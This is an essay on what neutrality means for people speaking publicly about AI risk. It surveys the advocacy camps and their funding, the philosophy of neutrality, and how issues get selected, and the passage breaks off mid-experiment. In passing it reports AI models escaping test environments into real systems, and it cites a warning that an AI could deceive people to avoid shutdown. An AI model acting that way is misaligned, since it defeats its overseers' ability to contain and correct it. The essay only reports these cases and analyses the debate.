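# Neutrality in public communication about AI risk

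## Who speaks about AI risk in public and what they disagree about

Researchers, campaigners, companies and politicians all speak to the public about the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Neutrality, meaning not favouring one side of a dispute, is hard to achieve because most people who know enough to inform the public also want something from it, such as a new law, a halt to development or the freedom to go on building. These speakers disagree about how likely the various harms are and which matter most, so even someone who says nothing false may help one side by choosing what to mention. The dispute is most organised in the United States, where several sides now have their own lobbyists and election funds.

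### The harms and benefits at issue

The most drastic warnings concern loss of control. AI safety advocates, who campaign for measures against severe harm from advanced AI, fear that developers will build systems that pursue unintended goals and that nobody can correct or switch off. In the worst case they foresee, humanity dies out. Their greatest worry is superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically everything. A mild loss of control came to light in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

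Other harms could occur without AI escaping human control. People can misuse AI to break into computer networks or fake a video of a politician. Some worry about concentrated power, in which a handful of companies or officials control a technology everyone else depends on. Forecasts about jobs differ. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, separates the view that AI will hollow out jobs from the views that it will reshape them gradually or create new ones, and allows that all of this could happen at once. Biased software can discriminate when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Campaigners also worry about children who use AI products. People also expect to pay for the large amounts of electricity that AI data centres use. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity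 rates.

People who favour faster AI development argue that caution also harms people. According to Prospect magazine, accelerationists believe that AI will save lives and that we therefore owe it to future generations to speed up research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, do not share the accelerationists' outlook but give examples of benefits that could be lost: some people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and some rules ban AI from giving legal advice. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients still wait years because clinical trials have not been reformed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 that regulation could also create a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source rivals, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety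 debate isn’t just polarized* (2023).

### The camps and their values

The fullest account of who campaigns on these questions is *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which sorts the field into six groups by belief, money and policy. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive American organisation, and the account is useful but has a viewpoint. For example, it calls the industry-backed camp the "Tech Right", although that camp's main election network has a separate arm for supporting Democrats. A conservative or an industry lobbyist would probably have grouped some campaigners differently.

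AI safety advocates want binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models, and they want both parties to take up the issue. Some, the purists around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would shut development down, which sets them against the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and against Anthropic. Gage described this split in *AI Factions*, the September 2026 edition of the map. Anthropic is the most contentious subject because it builds the technology and also pays for campaigns to regulate it. The day before the company's shares went on sale in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement against its risk-taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the group's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people have signed.

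*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the values behind this camp's research as mainly utilitarian, meaning that they aim to protect the interests of the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. AI ethics advocates campaign mainly against harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. They focus first on the people who carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues call these values egalitarian or prioritarian. A prioritarian holds that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. AI ethics advocates are also more confident than this camp that developers can prevent the harms if they choose to, and many object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present injustice.

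AI safety and AI ethics advocates disagree about facts as well as values. AI safety advocates generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that no one can control. AI ethics advocates give that outcome a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. Values alone don't determine how much someone worries about extinction. Somebody who cares most about the worst-off would still dread it if they thought it likely, since it would kill the worst-off too, and a utilitarian who thought it fanciful would have little reason to campaign about it. As Bristow and colleagues point out, both groups think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policy proposals.

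AI populists see AI mainly as a question of who holds wealth and power. As Gage summarises their analysis, most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with the way it is being developed now. AI populists regard surveillance, deepfakes and job loss as real harms, and also as issues that can draw people into a larger campaign over the distribution of wealth. Their main tactic is to push for a moratorium on new data centres, though some of them think this is the wrong fight. Their money comes from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry.

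Right-wing populists, whom Gage calls "MAGA Populists" after Donald Trump's slogan, also distrust large technology companies. Gage writes more about their fights than their philosophy, but the fights suggest that they value child safety, freedom from surveillance, and a say for the states. Senator Josh Hawley and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon opposed federal preemption, under which national law would override state AI laws, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Child safety campaigners are a similarly mixed group. They agree that companies should answer for harm to children but disagree about the remedy. The group Fairplay wants companies to check users' ages, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likens to an identity checkpoint on the internet.

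The industry-backed groups want light regulation and one federal law in place of many state ones. They argue that AI will bring abundance and that heavy rules entrench the leading companies and help China. They place a high value on growth, national strength and the freedom to build. The largest donors to their main network, Leading the Future, are Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman. These donors have an obvious financial interest in the outcome, as does Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the safety side.

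Gage's remaining group, the pragmatists, works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns. Kapoor and colleagues don't fit neatly into any of these camps. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they also called electricity and the internet "normal". In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues group AI executives who promise a century of progress within a few years with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. At the other extreme, they place people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

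Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and much more work on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm. They have founded an organisation to advance this outlook, partly through advocacy, so their aim is not neutral, even though their position can look like the middle ground.

Gage classifies organisations, but Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies narratives and compares four of them: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Any such scheme is hard to apply because the camps use the same words for different things. "Safety" means extinction risk to AI safety advocates, bias and discrimination to AI ethics advocates, and child protection to right-wing populists, while people on the industry side suspect the word is used to disguise rules that favour established companies. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving the word for extinction because that implies biased policing is not a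 safety issue for the people it harms.

### The politics of AI safety researchers and effective altruists

Many people who work on AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The usual figures for the politics of both groups come from two 2024 surveys. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists outside that field. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists identified as politically progressive to some extent. Four researchers (about 3%) and two effective altruists (about 1%) identified as conservative. The rest held a wide mix of views, including many that respondents wrote in themselves.

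The surveys also measured moral values. Both groups gave little weight to tradition, but effective altruists valued compassion more than the researchers did, and liberty less. Calling both groups "progressive" may therefore hide some real differences.

The respondents to these surveys were volunteers, so they may not be representative. AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and offered a $40 donation for each eligible respondent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had data from larger surveys said that *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* overstated one finding. That finding was about which causes effective altruists favour, but it came from the same sample as the answers about their politics. The data are also more than two years old, and they describe researchers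 and effective altruists, not the campaigners and donors of 2026. The scarcity of conservatives is probably the most reliable result, since only a very skewed sample could hide a large conservative minority. AE Studio warned that this scarcity could cause problems like those familiar from universities, especially as both communities took up policy advocacy.

### Charities, political nonprofits and super PACs

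American campaigns divide their work among three legal forms. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, directly or indirectly, and can lose its tax exemption if it does. It may hold public forums and publish voter guides if they are nonpartisan. Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, voter education that shows bias and has the effect of favouring a candidate breaks the rule, even if the charity's intentions were good. The ban also covers churches. Two churches, with the government's agreement, asked a federal court in Texas to block its enforcement, but the court dismissed the case on March 31, 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*.

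The ban applies only to campaigning for or against candidates, so charities may take strong positions on policy and, within limits, lobby legislators. A political nonprofit, or "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit. It may also campaign for or against candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, according to the IRS's *Political activity and social welfare*. Regulators never defined how to measure the balance between political and other activity, as PBS's *The rules that govern 501(c)(4)s* explains. These groups generally do not have to disclose their donors.

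Super PACs, which exist to spend money on elections, may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may not give to federal candidates or coordinate their advertising with them. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden, for instance when the reported donor is a nonprofit. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of January 2010, which allowed companies and unions to spend freely on elections.

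Both sides of the AI dispute combine these forms. Public First Action is affiliated with one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, and it is linked to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) with roughly $50 million and no disclosed donors. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by November 6, 2026. By Gage's count, the industry network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. A voter may therefore encounter the same cause in a charity's explainer, a nonprofit's lobbying drive and a super PAC's attack ad. The law requires the charity to avoid naming candidates in its explainer, so their absence is little evidence of how fairly the explainer treats the issue.

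### The surge of attention in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes his argument. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He argued that private companies should not be making that decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next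 decade.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies then added to the attention.

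Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because majorities of Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were receptive to criticism of the industry. Lichtenberg also mentions the availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people hear it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

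Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit them as incumbents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes this charge, but its reporters, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, thought it reckless not to take the insiders seriously. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and the charge fits a company's own warnings better than those of someone who has just quit.

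Most of the people who read his post could not check it. They depend on speakers who have employers, donors, party ties or moral convictions, whether those speakers dismiss the danger or warn of it. Can such speakers inform the public neutrally, and should they try? They could be neutral in their aims, in the reasons they give, in how they treat the other sides or in their effect on the audience.

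## What it can mean for communication to be neutral

Philosophers have defined neutrality mainly for governments. They ask whether a state may favour one "conception of the good", meaning a religion or an ideal of how to live, over the others its citizens hold. Disputes about AI are usually about what will happen and which laws to pass, so these definitions need some adapting to apply to people speaking about AI.

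### Four senses of neutrality

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten divides a government decision into the officials' intentions, the policy they adopt and its effects. Neutrality has two senses when applied to intentions, because what officials want to bring about can differ from their basic reason for acting. It has one sense when applied to the policy and another when applied to its effects. The table below shortens Patten's definitions and adds a version of each for a speaker.

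| Sense | A state breaks it when | A speaker breaks it when |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | it adopts a policy in order to make one conception of the good more or less successful | they communicate in order to help or hinder one side |
| Reasons given | its basic reason for a policy is a judgement about the worth of one conception of the good | they rest their case, or their choice to speak, on values that only one side holds |
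| Treatment | its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others | they give one side more room, easier checks or kinder wording |
| Effect | its policy leaves one conception better or worse off than a baseline, and it does nothing to offset this | their audience ends up more favourable to one side than it would otherwise have been |

A government can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their reason is neutral, since they have no opinion on whether the religion is true, but they treat one religion better than the rest. In another of Patten's cases, a council opens a field to any team sport in a town with many softball players and a handful of cricketers. The council treats both groups neutrally by giving them the same right to the field, but the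 effect is not neutral, because the softball players can play while the cricketers still can't raise a team.

Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality, used the word more strictly. According to *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), Raz held that people are neutral only if they can affect how the sides fare, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. He called equal help that comes about for other reasons "by-product neutrality".

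Not all of this applies to speakers. Patten bases the state's duty on fairness, because a government that taxes everyone to advance some people's ideal denies the others a fair chance to pursue their own. He adds that this reason does not apply to individuals in the same way. A campaign group spends its donors' money, and nobody has to listen to it. The philosopher John Rawls (1997) made a similar distinction in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. He asks judges, officials and candidates to justify their positions on fundamental political questions by values that all citizens could share, but he exempts civil society and "media of any kind". So neither philosopher gives an AI company or a safety group a duty to be neutral in its aims. A speaker takes on that duty by holding a public office that requires it, or by claiming to be neutral.

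Unlike governments, speakers can also be neutral about a policy itself. Someone can explain a bill without taking a side on it, but a legislature must either pass it or not, so the legislature can be neutral only between the ways of life its citizens prefer.

Neutrality of treatment carries over best from states to communication, because outsiders can count words and compare how strictly a speaker checked each side's claims. Patten describes several ways for a state to achieve it, and each has a counterpart in communication. A speaker can stay out of the dispute, give each side comparable help, or provide only what every side needs, such as the text of a bill.

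Aims are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that officials often have several motives, which outsiders cannot always see, and that some philosophers therefore apply the test to the reasons officials give in public. Readers of a leaflet cannot always see its writer's motives either. Neutrality of effect is the hardest kind to apply to communication, because a speaker seldom finds out what the audience concluded and so cannot easily offset it, as a government can sometimes offset one policy with another.

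### The library explainer

Suppose a public library issues a two-page explainer on a bill that would require developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The first page covers which companies would have to test, who would check the results and what the penalties would be. The second gives the supporters' case, the opponents' case and the date of a public hearing. The library belongs to the local government and all residents pay for it, so Patten's fairness argument applies to it in a way that it would not apply to a campaign group.

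Suppose the librarians don't want to change anyone's mind. Of the first hundred readers, 40 already support the bill, 40 oppose it and 20 are undecided. After reading, 15 of the undecided support the bill and 5 oppose it, so readers now favour it by 55 to 45. The explainer is neutral in aim but not in effect, though nobody at the library did anything wrong. If the librarians had included an estimate of what the tests would cost, most of the undecided might have opposed the bill instead.

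Now suppose the librarians invite the leading group on each side to write 150 words, and print both statements unaltered in the same type. The supporters write that the tests will guarantee the safety of every released model, which no test can do. The opponents write that students would have to pay for tests on their class projects, although the bill covers only companies that spend more than a set amount on training. The librarians have treated the two sides identically, but a reader who trusts both statements comes away with two false beliefs, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

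Communication can also have a neutral aim but reasons that are not neutral. The library's director might pick this bill out of forty before the legislature because the director thinks preventing human extinction matters more than anything else on the list. The director may sincerely want residents to make up their own minds about testing, which is a neutral aim, but chose the bill based on a ranking of values that many residents would reject.

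The reverse happens if the library would receive a grant when the bill passes, and the staff write the explainer to help it pass. They make no judgement about the bill's merits, but they are working for one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter principle for states that would rule this out. It forbids a government from promoting some conceptions of the good over others, even to pursue a neutral end such as civil peace.

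### Accuracy, impartiality, balance, silence and nonpartisanship

People often use these words as if they meant the same as neutrality, but each can come apart from it.

Accuracy concerns whether statements are true. If the librarians listed every drawback of the testing bill and none of its benefits, each sentence could be accurate and the list would still favour the bill's opponents. The library's explainer has the opposite problem, because it treats both sides equally but its unchecked statements make it inaccurate.

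Impartiality means applying the same standard whoever benefits, as a judge can do while still ruling for one party. If the librarians check ten claims from each side by the same method and find one false claim among the supporters' and five among the opponents', publishing the results is impartial and will probably hurt the opponents. It would not be neutral on Raz's strict definition. Iwasa cites the philosopher Leslie Green's observation that Rawls and Ronald Dworkin sometimes seem to mean little more than impartiality or fairness by "neutrality", which explains some of the confusion.

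Raz also separated neutrality from fairness, using an example from Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older, stronger child will win. The father has been neutral, but the younger child has grounds for complaint. The library would be in the father's position if it offered each side a free display table and only one side could afford to print anything.

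Balance usually means equal space, or a position halfway between the sides. Iwasa uses arithmetic to show a flaw in the halfway version. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a supply of 1 unit is equally far from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1 unit, the same supply gives that person everything they asked for. Similarly, a law that covers only the largest companies has its own supporters, even though it may look balanced between people who want no testing law and people who want a halt to development. A library that presented this law as the sensible middle would be taking its supporters' side.

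A library that refuses to discuss the bill may not be neutral, because residents will then learn about it from advertisements, which helps whichever side buys more of them. Raz gave the example of Uruguay, which had no trade with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have sold a useful commodity to both countries, but only one of them lacked it. Withholding the commodity seems to hurt the country with the shortage, but most people would say that Uruguay broke its neutrality if it began deliveries after the fighting had started. Raz concluded that whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline, and that reason cannot settle which baseline to use.

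Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations settle the question. His rule gives a sensible answer when a library explains every major bill except this one, because residents had grounds to expect an explainer. Iwasa objects that people in the same circumstances can have different rational expectations, and the rule would indeed be little help to a new library with no past practice.

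Nonpartisanship is the easiest of these to confuse with neutrality in American debates. If legislators from both parties sponsor the testing bill and the librarians urge residents to support it, the librarians have taken a side without aligning themselves with a party. The tax rules for charities allow this. The librarians can also report in their explainer that nearly every member of one party voted against the bill without favouring either party, as long as they would have reported the opposite vote in the same way.

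### Neutral speakers and neutral forums

The library could also hold a public meeting where a safety campaigner and a lobbyist for AI developers each speak for twenty minutes and answer questions from the same audience. The meeting would be neutral in treatment, as the council was when it opened its field to every team sport, even though neither speaker is neutral in aim or claims to be.

Speakers in a forum of this kind don't have to be neutral themselves and can argue openly for what they believe. Such a forum also fits Rawls's view of civil society. He wanted "full and open discussion" there and did not expect any single idea or principle to govern it. A society could therefore inform itself fairly well with very few neutral speakers if it had enough neutral forums.

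However, a forum's organisers face most of the same choices as the author of an explainer. They decide which sides are represented, and a meeting with one campaigner and one lobbyist leaves out people who think the bill is too weak, or who care more about biased software than about dangerous abilities. They also choose how to word the question, and "Should AI be safe?" would favour the bill's supporters. Rules of debate do not make the speakers accurate, and an audience that cannot check technical claims may believe the more skilled speaker.

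### Why neutrality of effect is out of reach

The argument against neutrality of effect is that people sometimes change their minds when they learn facts relevant to a choice, and those facts, even when true, usually favor one side. To keep the effect neutral, a speaker would have to withhold such a fact or add something that exactly offsets its influence.

Patten, following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) and others, makes a parallel argument about governments. Even basic liberties are not neutral in their effects, because people who are free to leave a dull or unpopular way of life often will. Almost no policy can meet a standard of neutral effects, so the standard does not help distinguish fair policies from unfair ones. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, also finds no feasible way to make laws neutral in their effects on religion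 or on people's conceptions of the good. He asks instead that laws have neutral aims, and treats whether the remaining burdens are fair as a further question.

The claim that any true information helps some side is a little too strong. News of a hearing date might bring out equal numbers of supporters and opponents, or the effects of several facts might cancel out. But nobody can count on such a balance, and trying to force it would do harm. To turn the 15–5 split among the undecided readers into 10–10, the librarians would have to weaken the supporters' case or pad the opponents'. This would penalise whichever side had the more convincing evidence, so they could get closer to neutrality of effect only by giving up neutrality of treatment. They would also need a baseline for measuring effects. If misleading advertisements had already shifted residents' opinions, it is unclear whether a neutral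 explainer should leave those opinions as they are or restore them to what they were before.

Iwasa thinks that neutrality fails generally, not just in this sense. However, his arithmetic concerns only how close a single outcome comes to what each person wants, so it doesn't apply to a rule that gives everyone the same right, such as the right to book the sports field. He also makes a broader argument, taken from Michael Perry, that neutrality has no neutral foundation because any justification for it must favour some view of what is good.

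Patten accepts that last point but denies that it matters. The United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its reason would be partial, but it would still be neutral in the dispute. Likewise, the librarians don't need a standpoint above all values to be neutral about the bill. They can be neutral because they think it unfair to spend everyone's money campaigning for some people's opinions.

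Effects still matter to the other senses of neutrality. Neutral treatment needs a measure of what the sides receive, such as equal words for each side, space in proportion to each side's supporters, or equal scrutiny of each claim. These measures produce different explainers, and people will want to choose a measure partly by looking at the results. The librarians can at least choose one before they know whom it will favour, and print it on the page. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* makes the related point that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must depend on the deeper values behind the demand for neutrality.

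If someone's communication consistently helps one side, that is also a reason to question their aims. Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, reports the suspicion that liberal impartiality is "a sham", because the restraint that liberals ask of everyone so often produces the results that liberals want. As evidence of good faith, Nagel points to the American Civil Liberties Union, which defended the right of Nazis to demonstrate in Skokie even though most of its supporters presumably detested them. Similarly, a library whose staff favour AI regulation earns more trust if its usual format has sometimes produced a page that helped opponents of regulation.

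### When neutrality is the wrong aim

Many people who warn about AI, and some who want to speed it up, would say that they have no business being neutral. Their argument has four premises:

1. In some disputes one side is right, or one kind of mistake would be catastrophic.
2. A neutral speaker gives the mistaken side as much help as the other.
3. That help makes the wrong decision more likely.
4. People who can tell which side is right should not make the wrong decision more likely.

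It follows that they should take the right side openly. Nagel gives a version of this argument on behalf of liberalism's critics, who ask why they should refrain from acting on a belief "in deference to beliefs I think are false". A 2005 essay in The Hedgehog Review partly supports these critics, arguing that people should back away from a belief only when they have positive reasons to doubt it.

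The second premise is true of some kinds of neutrality and false of others. Librarians who print two unchecked statements do help the mistaken side. If they check both by the same method and remove what is false, they remain neutral in aim and treatment, even though the side with more false claims loses more of its text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar principle that Steven Wall proposed for governments, under which the state should be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank. Librarians who followed it would state as fact that the bill exempts small companies, but stay neutral on how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in danger.

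The appeal to extreme stakes has a different weakness, which is that both sides can make it. AI safety advocates point to the possible death of everyone, and accelerationists point to the people who will die of diseases that faster research might have cured. If the danger is real, the first stake is larger, because extinction would be permanent and would also kill the people those cures could save. But accelerationists dispute the probability of extinction, which the size of the stakes doesn't settle.

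Patten's account allows for emergencies. Officials have a substantial reason to be neutral, but weightier considerations can override it, particularly those that officials can advance only by departing from neutrality. Librarians who learn that a flood is coming should tell people to leave, without also presenting the case for staying. The AI bill is different because informed people dispute the danger, and because the library can serve public safety in other ways, such as publishing the evidence and hosting the hearing. A researcher who has first-hand knowledge of a hazard and holds no public office has a much better case for speaking out.

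The main reply to the argument is that people who take sides in a divided society should give reasons their opponents could reasonably accept. A law requiring safety tests for AI would bind even developers who think the danger is imaginary. Rawls held that people who propose terms for everyone must believe their fellow citizens could reasonably agree to them as free equals, without pressure. Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but he had no reason to accept it. Similarly, a campaigner who defends the law by citing a duty to trillions of unborn people gives opponents a reason they can understand but need not share. Most opponents already agree that manufacturers should check a product before it can hurt bystanders, so the campaigner could appeal to that instead. The same standard applies to the law's opponents, who meet it better by arguing that small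 companies shouldn't bear costs meant for large ones than by citing a duty to accelerate history.

This requires neutrality in the reasons given but lets speakers be as partial as they like in their aims. Rawls allowed people to argue from their own religious or moral doctrines at any time, as long as they also gave shared reasons in due course. He judged that the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition. Both took a side on a grave question of their day, often in religious language, and both supported basic constitutional values. Rawls also approved of arguing from listeners' beliefs that the speaker does not share, if the speaker openly admits this. A secular researcher who admitted not sharing a congregation's beliefs could still use them to argue for AI testing. Groups with different deeper values may come to back the same principles in this way, an agreement Rawls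 called an overlapping consensus.

AI campaigners can take this only as advice, because Rawls had in mind constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, which a product-testing bill may not be, and he did not apply it to campaigners even on those questions. The advice is sound for disputes about values, because a speaker who relies on one camp's values gives everyone else nothing to weigh. It is less useful for disputes about facts. Most supporters and opponents of the testing bill agree that human deaths and needless costs are bad, but they disagree about what AI systems will be able to do. Rawls expected citizens to reason from facts "open to public view", but much of the evidence about the most capable models is held inside the companies that build them.

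## Choosing which risks and benefits to talk about

A library that explains one bill out of forty has made a choice before it writes a word about the bill's supporters or opponents. This choice is issue selection: a speaker covers some risks, benefits and policies and omits others. A short argument concludes that issue selection rules out neutrality altogether:

1. Any communication covers only some issues.
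2. Covering one issue costs the others attention.
3. No value-free rule determines which issues to cover.

If this argument is right, every selection of risks and benefits takes a side. That applies to a safety group that writes only about extinction, a civil rights group that writes only about biased software, and a company that writes only about medical breakthroughs. It also applies to the library's choice of bill, even if its staff treat both sides of that bill evenly.

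### Power over the agenda

A two-page leaflet or a twenty-minute speech cannot cover every risk and benefit of AI, and neither can nearly anything else the public reads or hears about it. Longer documents also leave things out. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one research team collected 1,725 documented AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Few people would read a list that long, and the team sorted most of the risks into 24 categories. A reader of the categories alone cannot tell which distinctions between risks have been lost.

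Political scientists have treated omission as a form of power since the 1960s. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that every political organisation is biased towards some conflicts and against others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that researchers who study only votes and decisions miss how powerful people also keep issues that threaten them from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal or of being the only one to object, so the minutes would show no conflict.

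AI safety advocates have also avoided naming risks, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA. About ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, although most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would reject the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. It had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now regards as a mistake.

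AI ethics advocates describe harsher pressure. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers suffered professionally for speaking up about the harms of biased software, often at companies that now invest in AI safety advocates' concerns or at least claim to care about them.

Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that nobody can observe a decision that never happened, and that any agenda omits countless subjects no one wanted to discuss. An omission is therefore evidence of power only if somebody wanted to raise the issue and something held them back. The omission of risks from the joint submission meets this test, because a participant describes the worry that kept them out.

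### The count of UN submissions

The same essay gives a crude measure of what organisations leave out. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand it invited written submissions and received more than 1,500, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CeSIA downloaded 1,534 of them and searched for particular words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, or about 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risks. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one.

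The figure for "takeover" counts only one word, so it greatly understates how many organisations raised the idea. A commenter on the essay had an AI model read every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something like it. The African Union, for example, warned that an AI system could use deception to avoid being shut down. CeSIA's head then checked 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had labelled as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of these, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or a superintelligence beyond control.

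The share is 0.07%, 0.6% or 7%, depending on whether one counts the word "takeover", explicit talk of existential danger, or any concern about loss of control. The 0.6% figure may be too low, because at least 44 of the commenter's 108 submissions were not among the 64 that CeSIA's head re-examined, and some of those may also have mentioned extinction. Both recounts relied on AI models to classify the texts. The comparison with "cyber" is also uneven, because "cyber" appears within common words such as "cybersecurity", while people who fear a takeover can describe it in many other ways.

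Even 7% is a small share, and CeSIA's head attributes the silence partly to self-censorship. The joint submission shows that this happens. But Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Most of these organisations had probably never campaigned about takeover and wanted to raise other issues with the UN. The essay itself estimates that fewer than five core AI safety organisations engage with the UN outside the Dialogue.

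The design of the consultation may also have affected which risks organisations raised. The questionnaire that the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) answered invited organisations to select up to four priorities from a list of themes taken from a General Assembly resolution. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four discussion clusters in the co-chairs' draft: opportunities and implications, the divide between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights. Loss of control had no heading of its own. An organisation that feared it would have ticked "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", as would one that cared about common technical standards, so ITU's statement that most groups other than governments ranked safety first is hard to interpret. The UN did not forbid other subjects, and it described the clusters as proposals that the consultation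 could still change. But a preset list can influence what people write about even if nobody intends to suppress a subject.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

AI ethics advocates rely on the second premise when they complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts the public in this way.

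Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, balanced for gender and political ideology. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

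In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They asked all three questions in the third. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers. The adjusted P value indicates roughly how easily chance could produce a change of that size, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

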